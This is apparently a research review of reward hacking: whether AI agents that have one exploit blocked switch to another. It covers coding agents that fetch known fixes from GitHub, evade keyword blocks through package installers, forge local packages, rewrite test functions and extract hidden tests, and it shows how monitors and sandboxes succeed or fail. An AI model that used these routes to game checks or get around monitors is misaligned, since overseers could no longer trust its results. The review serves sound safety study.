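The cases also show that the absence of known exploits may reflect a weak search. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers asked agents to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier methods often failed, but in 2024 an agent whose rewards came partly from a language model's judgments of progress succeeded 40 percent of the time without going down the levels. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until some other creature next to it looked like the Oracle, which the scoring code accepted. The loophole already existed, but earlier agents had not been good enough to find it. Yudkowsky's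 "context disaster" works the same way, except that nobody had applied a patch in the NetHack case.

The collections cannot show how often patches fail, even though two of the eight fixes in one collection preceded a new exploit. People are more likely to report a patch that led to a stranger exploit than one that worked, and they have little reason to report a search that merely got stuck. Some later exploits may also have gone unreported, since many of these projects ended soon after the fix.

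Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually report the final, successful experiment as though it were the only one, and that reviewers often punish those who don't. Exploits and the patches that dealt with them therefore disappear from the literature. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. That would help, but testing this argument would require a record of every patch in a set of projects and what the system did next, including cases where it found no new exploit.

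Dharna and colleagues argue that retraining a model against each newly discovered exploit cannot reliably prevent it from exploiting other weaknesses later, which is a stronger conclusion than their cases support. It may well be true, and later experiments on reward hacking by language models in training bear on it more directly. But their examples include a language model that turned every story into a wedding party, for which nobody reports a patch, and one that remarked that it was probably being tested, which involved no exploit to patch. In a third example, Ofria's organisms played dead, and repeated patching eventually worked.

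The cases are even weaker evidence about whether such a system would ever stop by itself. An evolutionary run has no safe exit, so it keeps copying and selecting until the researcher ends it, whether or not a good solution exists. In the carbon project, the physicists were the ones who gave up. The run's persistence therefore comes from the loop that the researcher wrote.

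## Training experiments in which exploits were blocked

Developers of language models routinely find an exploit, block it and continue training, and some now publish what the model did next. These reports provide much of the information missing from the older collections, though few describe controlled experiments. The reports cover reinforcement learning, a form of search during training in which a model attempts each task several times and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely.

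### A new rule for every loophole

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026) is the study closest to Yudkowsky's happiness story. It is about regulation, and it adds a patch after each exploit and then continues training. A model reads a description of some rules, a role (such as an air traveller who wants a low fare) and a list of what earns or loses points. It then writes a plan in ordinary prose, without being asked to look for loopholes.

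A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the outcome of each plan. It identifies which actions from a fixed list the plan involves, applies written rules about their consequences, and adds up the points. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is not shown the list of actions or the rules about consequences. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a new rule to close it and adds that rule to the next prompt. A standard run has ten rounds of six plans each.

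The reward for a plan that obeys the current rules is

reward = eligibility + rank.

Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not. Rank runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the plan scored against the other valid plans in its round. A plan that breaks a rule gets nothing.

Suppose the best score so far is 300 and a round produces six plans. Two break a rule, and the other four score 120, 180, 250 and 340. If the ranks are evenly spaced, those four get rewards of 0.5, 0.83, 1.17 and 2. The average over all six is 0.75, and training makes plans above the average more likely and plans below it less likely. The plan that scored 120 becomes less likely, even though it obeyed every rule and may not have used a loophole. The likelihood of the plan that scored 340 is increased the most. If that plan used a loophole, a new rule closes it in the next round, but later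 plans are still compared with the score of 340.

The 72 simulated environments come in three sets. For the 32 historical ones, the researchers took real regulations with known loopholes, removed the amendments that later closed them, and kept those amendments as an answer key. One environment covers the American rule on share sales that company insiders plan in advance, and another covers a bankruptcy manoeuvre called the Texas two-step. For the 20 synthetic environments, the researchers planted loopholes in made-up institutions. The 20 fictional ones have the same loopholes and payoffs but are set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

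Training recovered 61.25 percent of the historical loopholes. An untrained copy of the model, given the same kind of growing list of rules in its prompt, recovered 42.81 percent. The researchers also tried two other methods with the same budget of 60 plans. One sampled all 60 at once with no new rules, and the other was an evolutionary search in which a language model combined and altered the better plans.

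| Method | Historical (%) | Synthetic (%) | Fictional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with new rules | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Prompting with new rules | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Sampling 60 plans at once | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

Training beat prompting by 18 points but the best alternative by only 7.5, so comparing it with prompting alone exaggerates its effect. Sampling from the untrained model recovered 53.75 percent of the historical loopholes, so the model could already find most of what training found.

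It did slightly worse than evolutionary search on the synthetic set of invented environments, and clearly worse than both evolutionary search and simple sampling on the fictional set. The researchers suggest this is because each invented environment has a single planted weakness, which leaves little to find after the first success. Real regulations have many weaknesses, so a search that continues past its first success has more to gain. That is plausible, but changing the setting also made more difference than most changes of method. Sampling recovered 44 percent of the planted loopholes in their synthetic form and 61 percent of the same loopholes in their fictional form.

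Memory may also have helped the model with the historical set, because people have written about those loopholes for years. In the drug patent environment, the model's first exploits led to rules like those the United States adopted in 2003 and then in 2013, and its later exploits led to reforms that Congress has only debated. The researchers present this as the model retracing the history of regulation, but a model that had read about that history could produce the same sequence.

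Better evidence that training taught something general comes from a model that the researchers trained only on the historical set and tested on the two invented sets. Its best checkpoint, or saved version, scored over 15 points higher at recovering the planted loopholes than models trained directly on those sets. Choosing the best checkpoint afterwards inflates the figure somewhat, but a model that had only memorized particular loopholes would have gained little in an invented setting such as a magical academy.

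### Penalties, defences and longer runs

The happiness story begins with a penalty of 100 points, and the researchers tested whether larger penalties would have helped. Their scoring lists already included penalties. In the social media environment, a plan lost 10 points if the platform removed its content and 100 if it suspended the account. They multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes recovered hardly changed, even at a factor of 20.

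The reward formula partly explains this. It uses ranks and records instead of raw points, so a larger penalty matters only if it changes which plan comes out ahead. Removing the penalties also made little difference, which suggests that most successful plans avoided what was penalized, such as having an account suspended.

The researchers then tried several changes to the training on three of the historical environments. The strongest defence was to make the model's writing less random, which lowered the average share of loopholes recovered from 0.70 to 0.57. The share fell by 0.1 in two of the environments and by 0.2 in the third. At certain settings, some of the other defences, such as penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour, gave an average of 0.73, higher than with no defence. Differences of a few hundredths are probably noise, and with only three environments even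 the fall to 0.57 is uncertain.

In the longest test, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical environments. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, reaching 65 in airline ticketing, 64 in drug patents, 46 in federal procurement, 32 in credit cards and 12 in the National Basketball Association's salary cap. In the patent and credit card cases, later plans kept the old exploit and adapted its description to the wording of the new rules.

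This is the study's best evidence that blocked systems keep switching, but the scores are less alarming. The highest-scoring airline plan appeared in the first round and the highest-scoring credit card plan in the second, and the other three environments had all peaked by round 50. In the final round, one plan in six passed in airline ticketing and none passed in the other four environments. The accumulating rules had made exploitation much less profitable but had not ended it. A single round with no passing plans doesn't show that the search had run out of exploits.

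The study's main weakness is that it rewards the model for beating the previous best under the rules. Once a loophole has set the record, an honest plan may be unable to beat it, leaving a better exploit as the only way to earn the full reward. In ordinary training, the score needed for full reward doesn't rise this way. The researchers' loop is therefore partly responsible for the persistence seen in the long runs, as it was in the evolutionary experiments. The study also included no comparison run without new rules, so it can't show how many of the later loopholes the model would have found anyway.

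Another weakness is that a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges which loopholes each plan exploits. The same model also runs the simulation and writes the new rules. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments and found that 93 matched human labels, which is good, considering that the two people who first labelled the pairs agreed on only 83. But in three of the seven errors, the model credited a plan with exploiting a loophole when the plan did what the amendment required. The model also gives broad plans generous credit. It counted one paragraph of advice to airline passengers, which covered skipped flight segments, carry-on luggage, fuel surcharges and frequent flyer accounts, as a match for nine of the ten amendments on its answer key.

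The result on malice is more convincing. When told bluntly to hack the system and find a loophole, the model often refused. When it was only trying to score well, it almost never refused, and it produced plans that exploited the same kinds of loophole. When later asked to review the plans produced in training, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. This kind of training can evidently produce harmful plans without a harmful request, and a filter for bad intentions would miss most of them.

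### Coding agents that look up the answer

Commercial training is messier than a simulation, but it doesn't reward a model for beating its own record. Much of it has an agent fix software bugs. Developers take a real project from GitHub, a website that hosts code, and restore it to how it was before someone fixed a particular bug. The agent earns a reward if its own fix passes the project's tests. Since the original fix is already public, the agent can look it up instead of working one out.

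Alibaba's Qwen team described this problem in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (February 2026). Developers already knew that agents could find later versions of the code in the project's history, stored by the version-control program git. The team therefore removed the usual traces of those versions and the link to the online copy. Later in training, agents began to reconnect the project to GitHub, make a new copy of it or download its history with other tools.

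The team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and the name of a common download tool, such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. It kept network access on because agents need it to install software and read documentation. After inspecting some attempts by hand, the team reported that the block had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking.

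That conclusion went further than the evidence, because the rule covers a combination of words and an agent can fetch a fix without using them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes an agent that had to repair the testing tool pytest. The agent installed a newer release through the ordinary package installer and read the fix there. Its command contained no repository link and none of the three words. Whether Qwen's agents did anything similar is unknown, but people who inspect attempts by hand can easily miss a route they aren't looking for.

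Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, measured a similar switch. They trained teams of agents in 147 environments and made 305 fixes to the environments' code during the run. In one set of repair tasks, agents had been able to read the real fix in the project's history. After the researchers removed it, a later audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues concluded that closing one route "often displaced the hack".

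Training would favour fetching because an agent that relied on its own repairs earned almost nothing, so nearly any working exploit would outscore it. But the audit does not include a count of the sessions that had used GitHub before the researchers cleaned the history. Some agents may have been using it all along, in which case the patch removed one exploit and made an existing one easier to see. The same doubt applies to Qwen's February report, and there the agents were also becoming more capable as training went on.

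By June 2026 the Qwen team had changed its mind about hardening. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), it wrote that cleaning project histories and disabling the network where possible were useful but insufficient, because improving agents could still discover unanticipated shortcuts. The team found that in environments it had already hardened, agents searched the project's history in 21 percent of attempts, but those attempts passed the tests slightly less often than average. Hardening had apparently removed the benefit of searching the history without stopping agents from trying it. Only 4 percent of attempts retrieved material containing the solution, but 72 percent of those passed, compared with 60 percent overall.

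The team responded by adding a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, network connections and edited files, and compares it with a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the reward. At intervals during training, a reviewing agent examines recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and looks for new shortcuts. The team adds any that recur to the list as training continues.

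The team compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it on three software repair benchmarks. With monitored training, the average hack rate (the share of attempts that triggered the monitor) fell from 37.76 percent to 1.31 percent. Clean solutions, which passed the tests without triggering the monitor, rose from 40.22 percent to 60.53 percent. In the run without a monitor, test results could stay high while clean performance collapsed late in training.

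These effects are large, but an exploit missing from the list counts as clean. The same monitor was used to shape the training and measure the results. If the model had switched to an exploit that neither the list nor the reviewer recognized, the figures would look just as good, and could look better because those solutions would be counted as clean. An independent reviewer who did not work from the list would provide a stronger test.

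The model without a monitor passed the tests in about 69 percent of attempts, counting both clean and flagged solutions, and the model with one passed in about 61 percent. The monitor therefore lowered the apparent success rate by nearly 8 points. The 20-point rise in clean solutions does not necessarily mean that the model became that much better at repairing software. Without a monitor, the model may have looked up answers to some problems it could have solved itself, and its solutions to those problems would count as clean once it stopped looking.

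*The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective, citing Skalse and colleagues. But their theorem shows only that such an objective can be hacked, not that it will be. The paper's own results fit this weaker claim, since the exploits its monitor could recognize nearly disappeared even though the monitor was imperfect.

### Cases in which the block seems to have worked

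Xiaomi's developers searched for exploits before training began. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, they isolated each environment from the network, deleted leftover files that might reveal a solution, and kept only the project history from before the fix. They then had a "hack agent" look for remaining leaks, and it found many routes that they hadn't seen in training. They closed those and ran the agent again, repeatedly finding further weaknesses, until it could not find a working exploit in any environment.

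*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes a similar cycle, in which one agent attacks a test, another patches it, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. Each patch forces the attacker to reveal previously hidden exploits. The attacking agents in both projects were told to cheat, so their persistence is expected. The results show that a first round of patches usually leaves more exploits to find, but not that a model trained to repair software would find them.

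Xiaomi's training run provides some evidence on that. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training for both sizes of model. The developers also audited attempts during training and gave confirmed hacks no reward, so the result doesn't show which measure contributed most to the low rate. "Confirmed" matters here for the same reason that "clean" did in Qwen's study. And since each training batch contained about 25,000 attempts, a rate just under 2 percent would still mean almost 500 hacks per batch. But the rate didn't climb, and it should have if the search had found a new, rewarded route that the auditors could recognize, because training would have reinforced it.

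In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) blocked two git commands that can reveal the real fix, "git log" and "git show", both when they collected examples for the model to imitate and during reinforcement learning. An agent that tried either command received a warning to use something else. When they tested the finished model on 500 repair tasks, it solved 61.4 percent with the commands blocked and 58.4 percent with them available. An earlier version, which had only imitated examples, solved 57.8 percent with the commands blocked and 57.0 percent with them available.

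If the model had learned to cheat whenever it could, its score should have risen when it got the chance, but the score did not rise. Song and colleagues suggest that the model never learned to exploit the commands because training gave it no opportunity. It tried to exploit them in 28 cases but solved only 57 percent of those tasks, about the same as its overall rate. The earlier version had tried in 51 cases, so reinforcement learning with the block in place may have made such attempts rarer.

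The 3-point fall in performance amounts to only 15 tasks, so it may be due to chance. The absence of any gain is more interesting, because it suggests that blocking an exploit from the start can prevent an agent from becoming skilled at using it, whereas a later block has to counteract behaviour that training has already reinforced. However, Song and colleagues left the network open so that agents could install software, and they counted only the git commands. Their count would miss an agent that learned to find fixes on the web.

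*Steering RL Training* is the most controlled of these experiments. It is a benchmark of training interventions that grew out of a research programme run by the AI researcher Neel Nanda. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems. The instructions mentioned that the function run_tests() would check each solution, but did not say that the model could replace this function with its own. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 percent of its answers. After 80 to 100 training steps, the model had discovered the loophole in every run with no intervention, and the resulting models cheated 79 percent of the time.

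Some of their replacement functions checked nothing. Others tested only a few easy cases, printed results instead of checking them, or contained wrong answers to match a wrong solution. Blocking any one of these tricks would have left the others available.

The researchers instead used a monitor that had access to the real tests. It flagged any answer whose code passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones, no matter how the model had arranged this. Penalizing flagged answers reduced cheating to about zero. Screening, which left flagged answers out of the training, ended with cheating at 0.9 percent. Both sets of models also became better at programming than models trained in an environment without the loophole.

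Screening did slightly worse because it gave the model no reason to avoid cheating. It ignored flagged answers but could still reward an answer that solved the problem properly and also replaced the checking function. Such answers became more common, along with some actual cheating.

Less accurate monitors produced less predictable results. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10 percent of the time and applied the penalty in three runs, the model still learned to cheat in one of them, and the cheating rate averaged 15 percent across the three. Across the experiments, cheating in most runs either stopped completely or rose to between 40 and 60 percent. A monitor that read the model's internal activity was right about only 80 percent of answers during training, but with a penalty it kept cheating at zero in all its runs.

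A simple calculation shows how a penalty can fail. In this benchmark the penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, so a cheat that the monitor caught earned nothing and one that it missed earned the full reward. Ignoring false alarms, cheating pays on average whenever

chance that the monitor misses a cheat > chance that an honest attempt succeeds.

If the monitor misses 10 percent of cheats and the model can honestly solve 30 percent of the problems, honest attempts earn more reward than cheating. But cheating earns twice as much on problems that the model can solve only 5 percent of the time. A larger penalty would reverse this, but it would also make false alarms more harmful, and inaccurate penalties already made the model worse at programming.

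In the runs that learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training, though there were too few runs to be sure why. Earlier work that *Steering RL Training* cites found that penalizing visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

### Why some patches held

The patches that held usually covered the whole mechanism of an exploit. Nanda's group could penalize every way of replacing the test function because its monitor checked the result, and isolating an environment from the network stops downloads whatever command the agent uses. But Qwen's February rule looked for particular words, and many of the automatically written rules in the regulation study had the same weakness.

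In one case from Zarov and colleagues, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. They could see the test programs, and an existing compiler was available on the same machine. The environment's designers had foreseen that an agent might store the right outputs in a table, so they graded each compiler on altered copies of the programs. But the alterations only renamed things and changed the spacing. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247 points, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

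The researchers then altered the programs more deeply, for instance by writing numbers in a different form and adding unnecessary brackets, and the table failed on 98.6 percent of them. They regard even this as incomplete. These alterations targeted one kind of table. The full solution is to generate new programs for every test, because no table can contain the answers to programs that did not exist when the agent made it.

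A patch also has to be one the agent can't tamper with. Zarov and colleagues' agents had almost complete control of their machines and could rewrite nearly any file, including the tools that might check for tampering. The researchers therefore kept the reference answers elsewhere, enforced network limits from outside, and compared important files with a record made at the start. They rejected a rule that would cancel grading whenever a protective barrier failed, because an agent could break the barrier on purpose to escape a bad grade.

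Zarov and colleagues couldn't always turn off network access, because agents need it for legitimate work, so they wrote rules about which sites and pages an agent could reach after the initial set-up. Such rules can permit only what a task needs, much as Yudkowsky recommended. Qwen's monitor instead permits anything not on its list, so it depends on reviewers who keep finding new exploits at least as fast as the agents do.

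The remaining difference is how much reward honest work earns. Where it earns as little as 0.05, even a poor exploit will earn more. These training runs also gave agents little reason to stop. Song and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a repair that passed every test and 0 for one that did not, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a penalty for agents that ran out of turns before finishing. An agent that reported it could not fix the bug would have earned no more than one that submitted nonsense.

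## Tests of whether finished agents switch to another cheat

A finished agent has to deal with a closed route during the task. Most tests of this use coding agents. Researchers run a model in an environment that offers some way to reach the answer, run it again with that way closed, and compare the results. Agents in the second set of runs remember nothing of the first. When they find that something doesn't work, researchers can see from the record what they try next.

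### Three models with the network on and off

The best test so far is in *Shortcutting the Fix*, by Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026). They gave three open models 300 bugs to fix from SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark built from public software projects. Each model tried each task three times with network access, which put the real fixes within reach, and three times without. The researchers had removed later versions of the code from the local project history, so without network access a model could copy the real fix only from what it remembered from training.

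They counted four kinds of cheating: fetching the fix from the internet, searching the local history for it, writing it out from memory, and anything else, such as searching the disk for a newer copy of the code. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had tried to cheat and whether the cheat had helped.

| Model | Network | Tried to cheat (%) | Cheat helped (%) | Passed with a cheat's help (%) | Passed without it (%) |
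|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 60.7 | 43.8 | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 58.7 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 56.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | On | 84.7 | 71.2 | 63.9 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Off | 83.3 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | On | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Off | 91.0 | 34.0 | 26.3 | 50.6 |

(The last column is the overall pass rate minus the column before it.)

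Turning off the network hardly changed how often agents tried to cheat, but this is weak evidence of switching, because an agent has to try the network to learn that it is off, and the panel counted those failed tries. Changes in the agents' other behavior are better evidence. With the network off, the Qwen model searched the local history in 39 percent of runs, up from 20 percent, and tried to write the fix from memory in 57 percent, up from 33 percent. The other two models shifted in the same direction.

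With the network off, some of the cheating moved to other methods, but much less of it worked overall. Searching the history never worked, since there was nothing to find, but memory sometimes did. The share of runs in which memory helped the Qwen model rose from 21 percent with the network on to 34 percent with it off, while successful fetching fell from 64 percent to zero. The extra successes from memory therefore replaced about a fifth of the lost ones, compared with about a sixth for the GLM model and a third for DeepSeek's.

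The agents mostly replaced looking up fixes with honest repair. Passes without help from a cheat nearly tripled for the Qwen model and more than doubled for the GLM model, and overall pass rates fell by only 9 to 13 points. The agents had been looking up fixes for many bugs that they could repair themselves.

Whether recalling a fix counts as cheating is debatable. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) treats it as honest work because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins. By that definition, turning off the network cut successful cheating on these tasks to 0.3 percent of runs or less.

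Recall is also hard to judge. Ludwig and a co-author checked 100 of the Qwen model's runs with the network off and thought a cheat had helped in 24. The panel of judges, made up of the three models being tested, thought so in 30. Both flagged only 12 of the same runs.

Ludwig and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks. The DeepSeek model cheated successfully in 17 percent of runs with network access and 24 percent without it, almost entirely because the panel judged that it had used recall far more often. The judges disagreed on a quarter of those runs, and the share of the model's runs that passed the tests with a cheat's help stayed at 7.7 percent. The other two models' successful cheating fell from 6 or 7 percent to zero.

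Telling agents to write an original solution reduced attempts far more than closing the network did. But similar advice cut cheating by only 6 points in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts.

### Lower scores and forged packages

Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, ran a similar comparison in June 2026 but looked mainly at scores. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real bugs, and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 lost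 less than a point.

If Opus 4.8 retrieved 63 percent of its successful solutions, those solutions accounted for about 55 points of its score. It lost only 14 points after the restriction, so it must have passed most of those tasks some other way. Honest work is the most likely explanation, given NVIDIA's results, but Jain doesn't say what the agents tried once they were restricted. Some of the remaining passes may be cheats, because Cursor let the agents install packages from public registries, and one of Xiaomi's agents had used a package installer to get a fix during training.

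On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gap for Opus 4.8 was 4 to 5 points at its three lowest effort settings and 8 to 9 points at its two highest. A model that searches longer within a task apparently gains more when the answer is available. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people compare coding models, though its own model, Composer, had the largest gap of any model on SWE-bench Pro.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found the same pattern while repairing that benchmark. A leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. They also cite a parallel repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 new passes give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance between runs.

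Their runs with the network closed also produced a different cheat. Software usually depends on packages that other people wrote, and the Go programming language keeps copies of them on the machine. Some agents that couldn't fetch a fix edited those copies, or set up a fake local package source and used it to serve an invented version. The original grader ran in the same sandbox, so it tested the agent's work together with the forged package. The forgery didn't appear in the changes the agent submitted.

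This is a case of switching, and the second cheat is worse than the first. Copying the official fix at least produces working code, but code that relies on a forged package may work only on the machine where the agent forged it. However, showing that the block caused the forgeries would require knowing how often agents forged packages when they could still download the fix.

Dan and colleagues now apply each agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and grade that copy, so edits elsewhere on the machine no longer count. They also block all network access except to the model itself. Under these rules, and with many faulty tasks repaired or removed, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the remaining 642 tasks, which leaves almost no room for cheating to raise the score.

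### Agents that search when there is nothing to find

Gui tested nine models in an environment that, from the start, had no network access and no later versions in the project history. The agents could read files but not change them. Gui chose 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, that were intended to be hard enough to provoke cheating. Each model tried each task three times.

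Nearly every model went looking for the answer. Agents usually began with honest work and started searching when it stalled. They looked through the project history for later versions, then through the raw storage beneath it for deleted ones, and then across the whole disk for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. At least one agent tried this on every task except two simple ones: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for an image format.

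In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a timing bug in Linux's networking code. It guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere on the machine. It searched the disk, the project's origin and the storage for deleted versions, tried to reach the kernel's website, and searched the package caches. It found nothing, wrote "Let me settle on the plan", and went back to the task. GLM-5.3-Flash did much the same on a video-decoding bug. It tried to download the current code, checked that the connection was dead, looked for later versions in the history, and then worked out a fix by analysis.

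Both agents switched routes several times, which supports the narrow claim that blocked systems look for alternatives. But both stopped looking without anyone ending the run. The sandbox had closed every route they tried, and they could still do the work honestly, so these runs don't show what either agent would have done if it had found a route that worked, or if the task had been impossible.

Gui didn't compare the restricted environment with an open one, so the study can't show whether the restrictions increased any kind of search. The study may also overstate how serious the behaviour was, because its most severe category includes listing the libraries installed on the machine, which programmers often do for good reasons. Gui accepts this for one task, where the agents had to repair a faulty build system.

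That task was also the only one on which Claude Opus 4.8 did anything that fit Gui's categories. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that earlier users reported. Cursor's audit makes that hard to accept, because it found that the same model, when it had web access, retrieved fixes in most of its successes. Opus 4.8 may search less once it sees that the network is closed, or the difference may come from the effort setting, the instructions or the tasks.

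### Closing several routes at once

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested what happens when developers block several kinds of cheat at once. The tasks involve processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. Agents can do each task honestly, or they can cheat by skipping steps, reading stray files that contain answers, or tampering with the checks. The 13 models tested are now old, with Claude Opus 4.5 among the newest.

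Thaman removed access to stray files, randomized intermediate outputs, checked each step, and ran a stricter grader outside the agent's sandbox. Together, these four defences cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Task success went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The effects of the separate defences suggest that many agents that lost one exploit didn't replace it. Used alone, the defences lowered the exploit rate to 4.1, 5.2, 4.4 and 3.8 percent respectively. These reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 5.7 points that all four achieved together, so the defences seem to have overlapped. If agents had readily moved to whichever routes remained open, each defence alone would have achieved little, and only the combination would have worked.

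In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log. It came across a file that listed the answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the task without cheating.

Some switching could still have gone undetected, because the software that flagged exploits followed fixed rules and would miss a new kind. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no exploits, but 50 runs are too few to rule out rare ones.

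### Cheating returns when honest work gets harder

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more misleading material, but kept the available exploits the same. A typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had never cheated on the standard versions, but did so in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of runs on the hard ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing on their own, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be due to chance.

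Nobody blocked a cheat here, so this doesn't test whether agents switch to another one. It does support the arithmetic of patching, because making the task harder lowers the honest score, which has the same effect as improving the cheat. A model that behaves well on easy tasks may just have had no reason to cheat.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

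METR tried to estimate the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so Sol must have tried to cheat in every run on those tasks.

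METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, covers an earlier case. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) says METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. METR's figures show how common cheating can be in finished models, but they don't include a comparison in which METR closed a route the model had been using.

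In March 2026, Anthropic documented a more roundabout search by the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on BrowseComp, a test in which an agent must find obscure facts on the web. According to Rogero, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark the question came from, looked for the benchmark's answers online and decoded them. Anthropic found two runs where this worked and 16 where it failed.

The company's system card for the model, a published account of its abilities and risks, reports a small before-and-after test. When several copies of the model worked together on BrowseComp, Anthropic found 11 problems that they had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right, so its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Some correct answers on the second run could have come from leaks Anthropic didn't know about, but as in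 the coding tests, blocking the known leaks lowered the score much less than you might expect from the model's use of them.

### Whether blocked agents escalate

Rogero goes further and concludes from such cases that agents often escalate when one way of cheating is blocked. If they can't find leaked answers on the web, they fetch the test's source code from GitHub. If someone restricts GitHub, they look for workarounds, then for copies on other sites, and in at least one case they resorted to coordinated cyberattacks.

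No single agent took all these steps. Claude Opus 4.6 searched for source code on BrowseComp, Alibaba's Qwen agents found the workarounds while still in training, and OpenAI's agents carried out the cyberattacks against Hugging Face in July 2026. Each model could equally have had its own usual way of cheating, even though the cases look like one agent steadily escalating when they are listed in order of seriousness. Rogero writes more cautiously in the opening summary that models "may cheat more severely when stuck or blocked from easier paths".

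The claim that agents escalate to more harmful routes is easier to defend. The forged packages are an example, and Gui's agents did move from ordinary searches to more intrusive ones. But in NVIDIA's experiment, which observed the same models with a route open and closed, the main alternatives to downloading the fix were searching local files and recalling the fix from memory, and neither is more harmful than downloading. The agents used the routes that were available, and escalation would have required a more harmful route that also worked, which a well-sealed sandbox doesn't offer.

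Sometimes the next cheat is almost the same as the forbidden one. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed a folder containing the solution and the tests in the environment of each of 89 tasks, and recorded whenever an agent opened the files. They tried increasingly exact prohibitions, which reduced cheating in four of the five agents. The most exact one told agents not to read the contents of the folder. GLM-5.2, which had already run the scripts there, reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them. No other result in these tests is closer to Yudkowsky's original picture, though it is one trace, and the model added that it should be careful. Roth and colleagues monitored only that folder, so they would have counted a run as honest if the agent cheated without using it.

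If the argument is right, more capable models will find more ways around a block, but they won't necessarily cheat more often. Rogero describes the evidence on whether they do as mixed. Cursor found larger gaps in newer and stronger models, though less so for OpenAI's. Stronger models also cheated more on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except Anthropic's, but they cheated less on another, SpecBench. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5 percent, and never cheated on the standard tasks, while o3 succeeded almost as often and cheated in 11.8 percent of runs.

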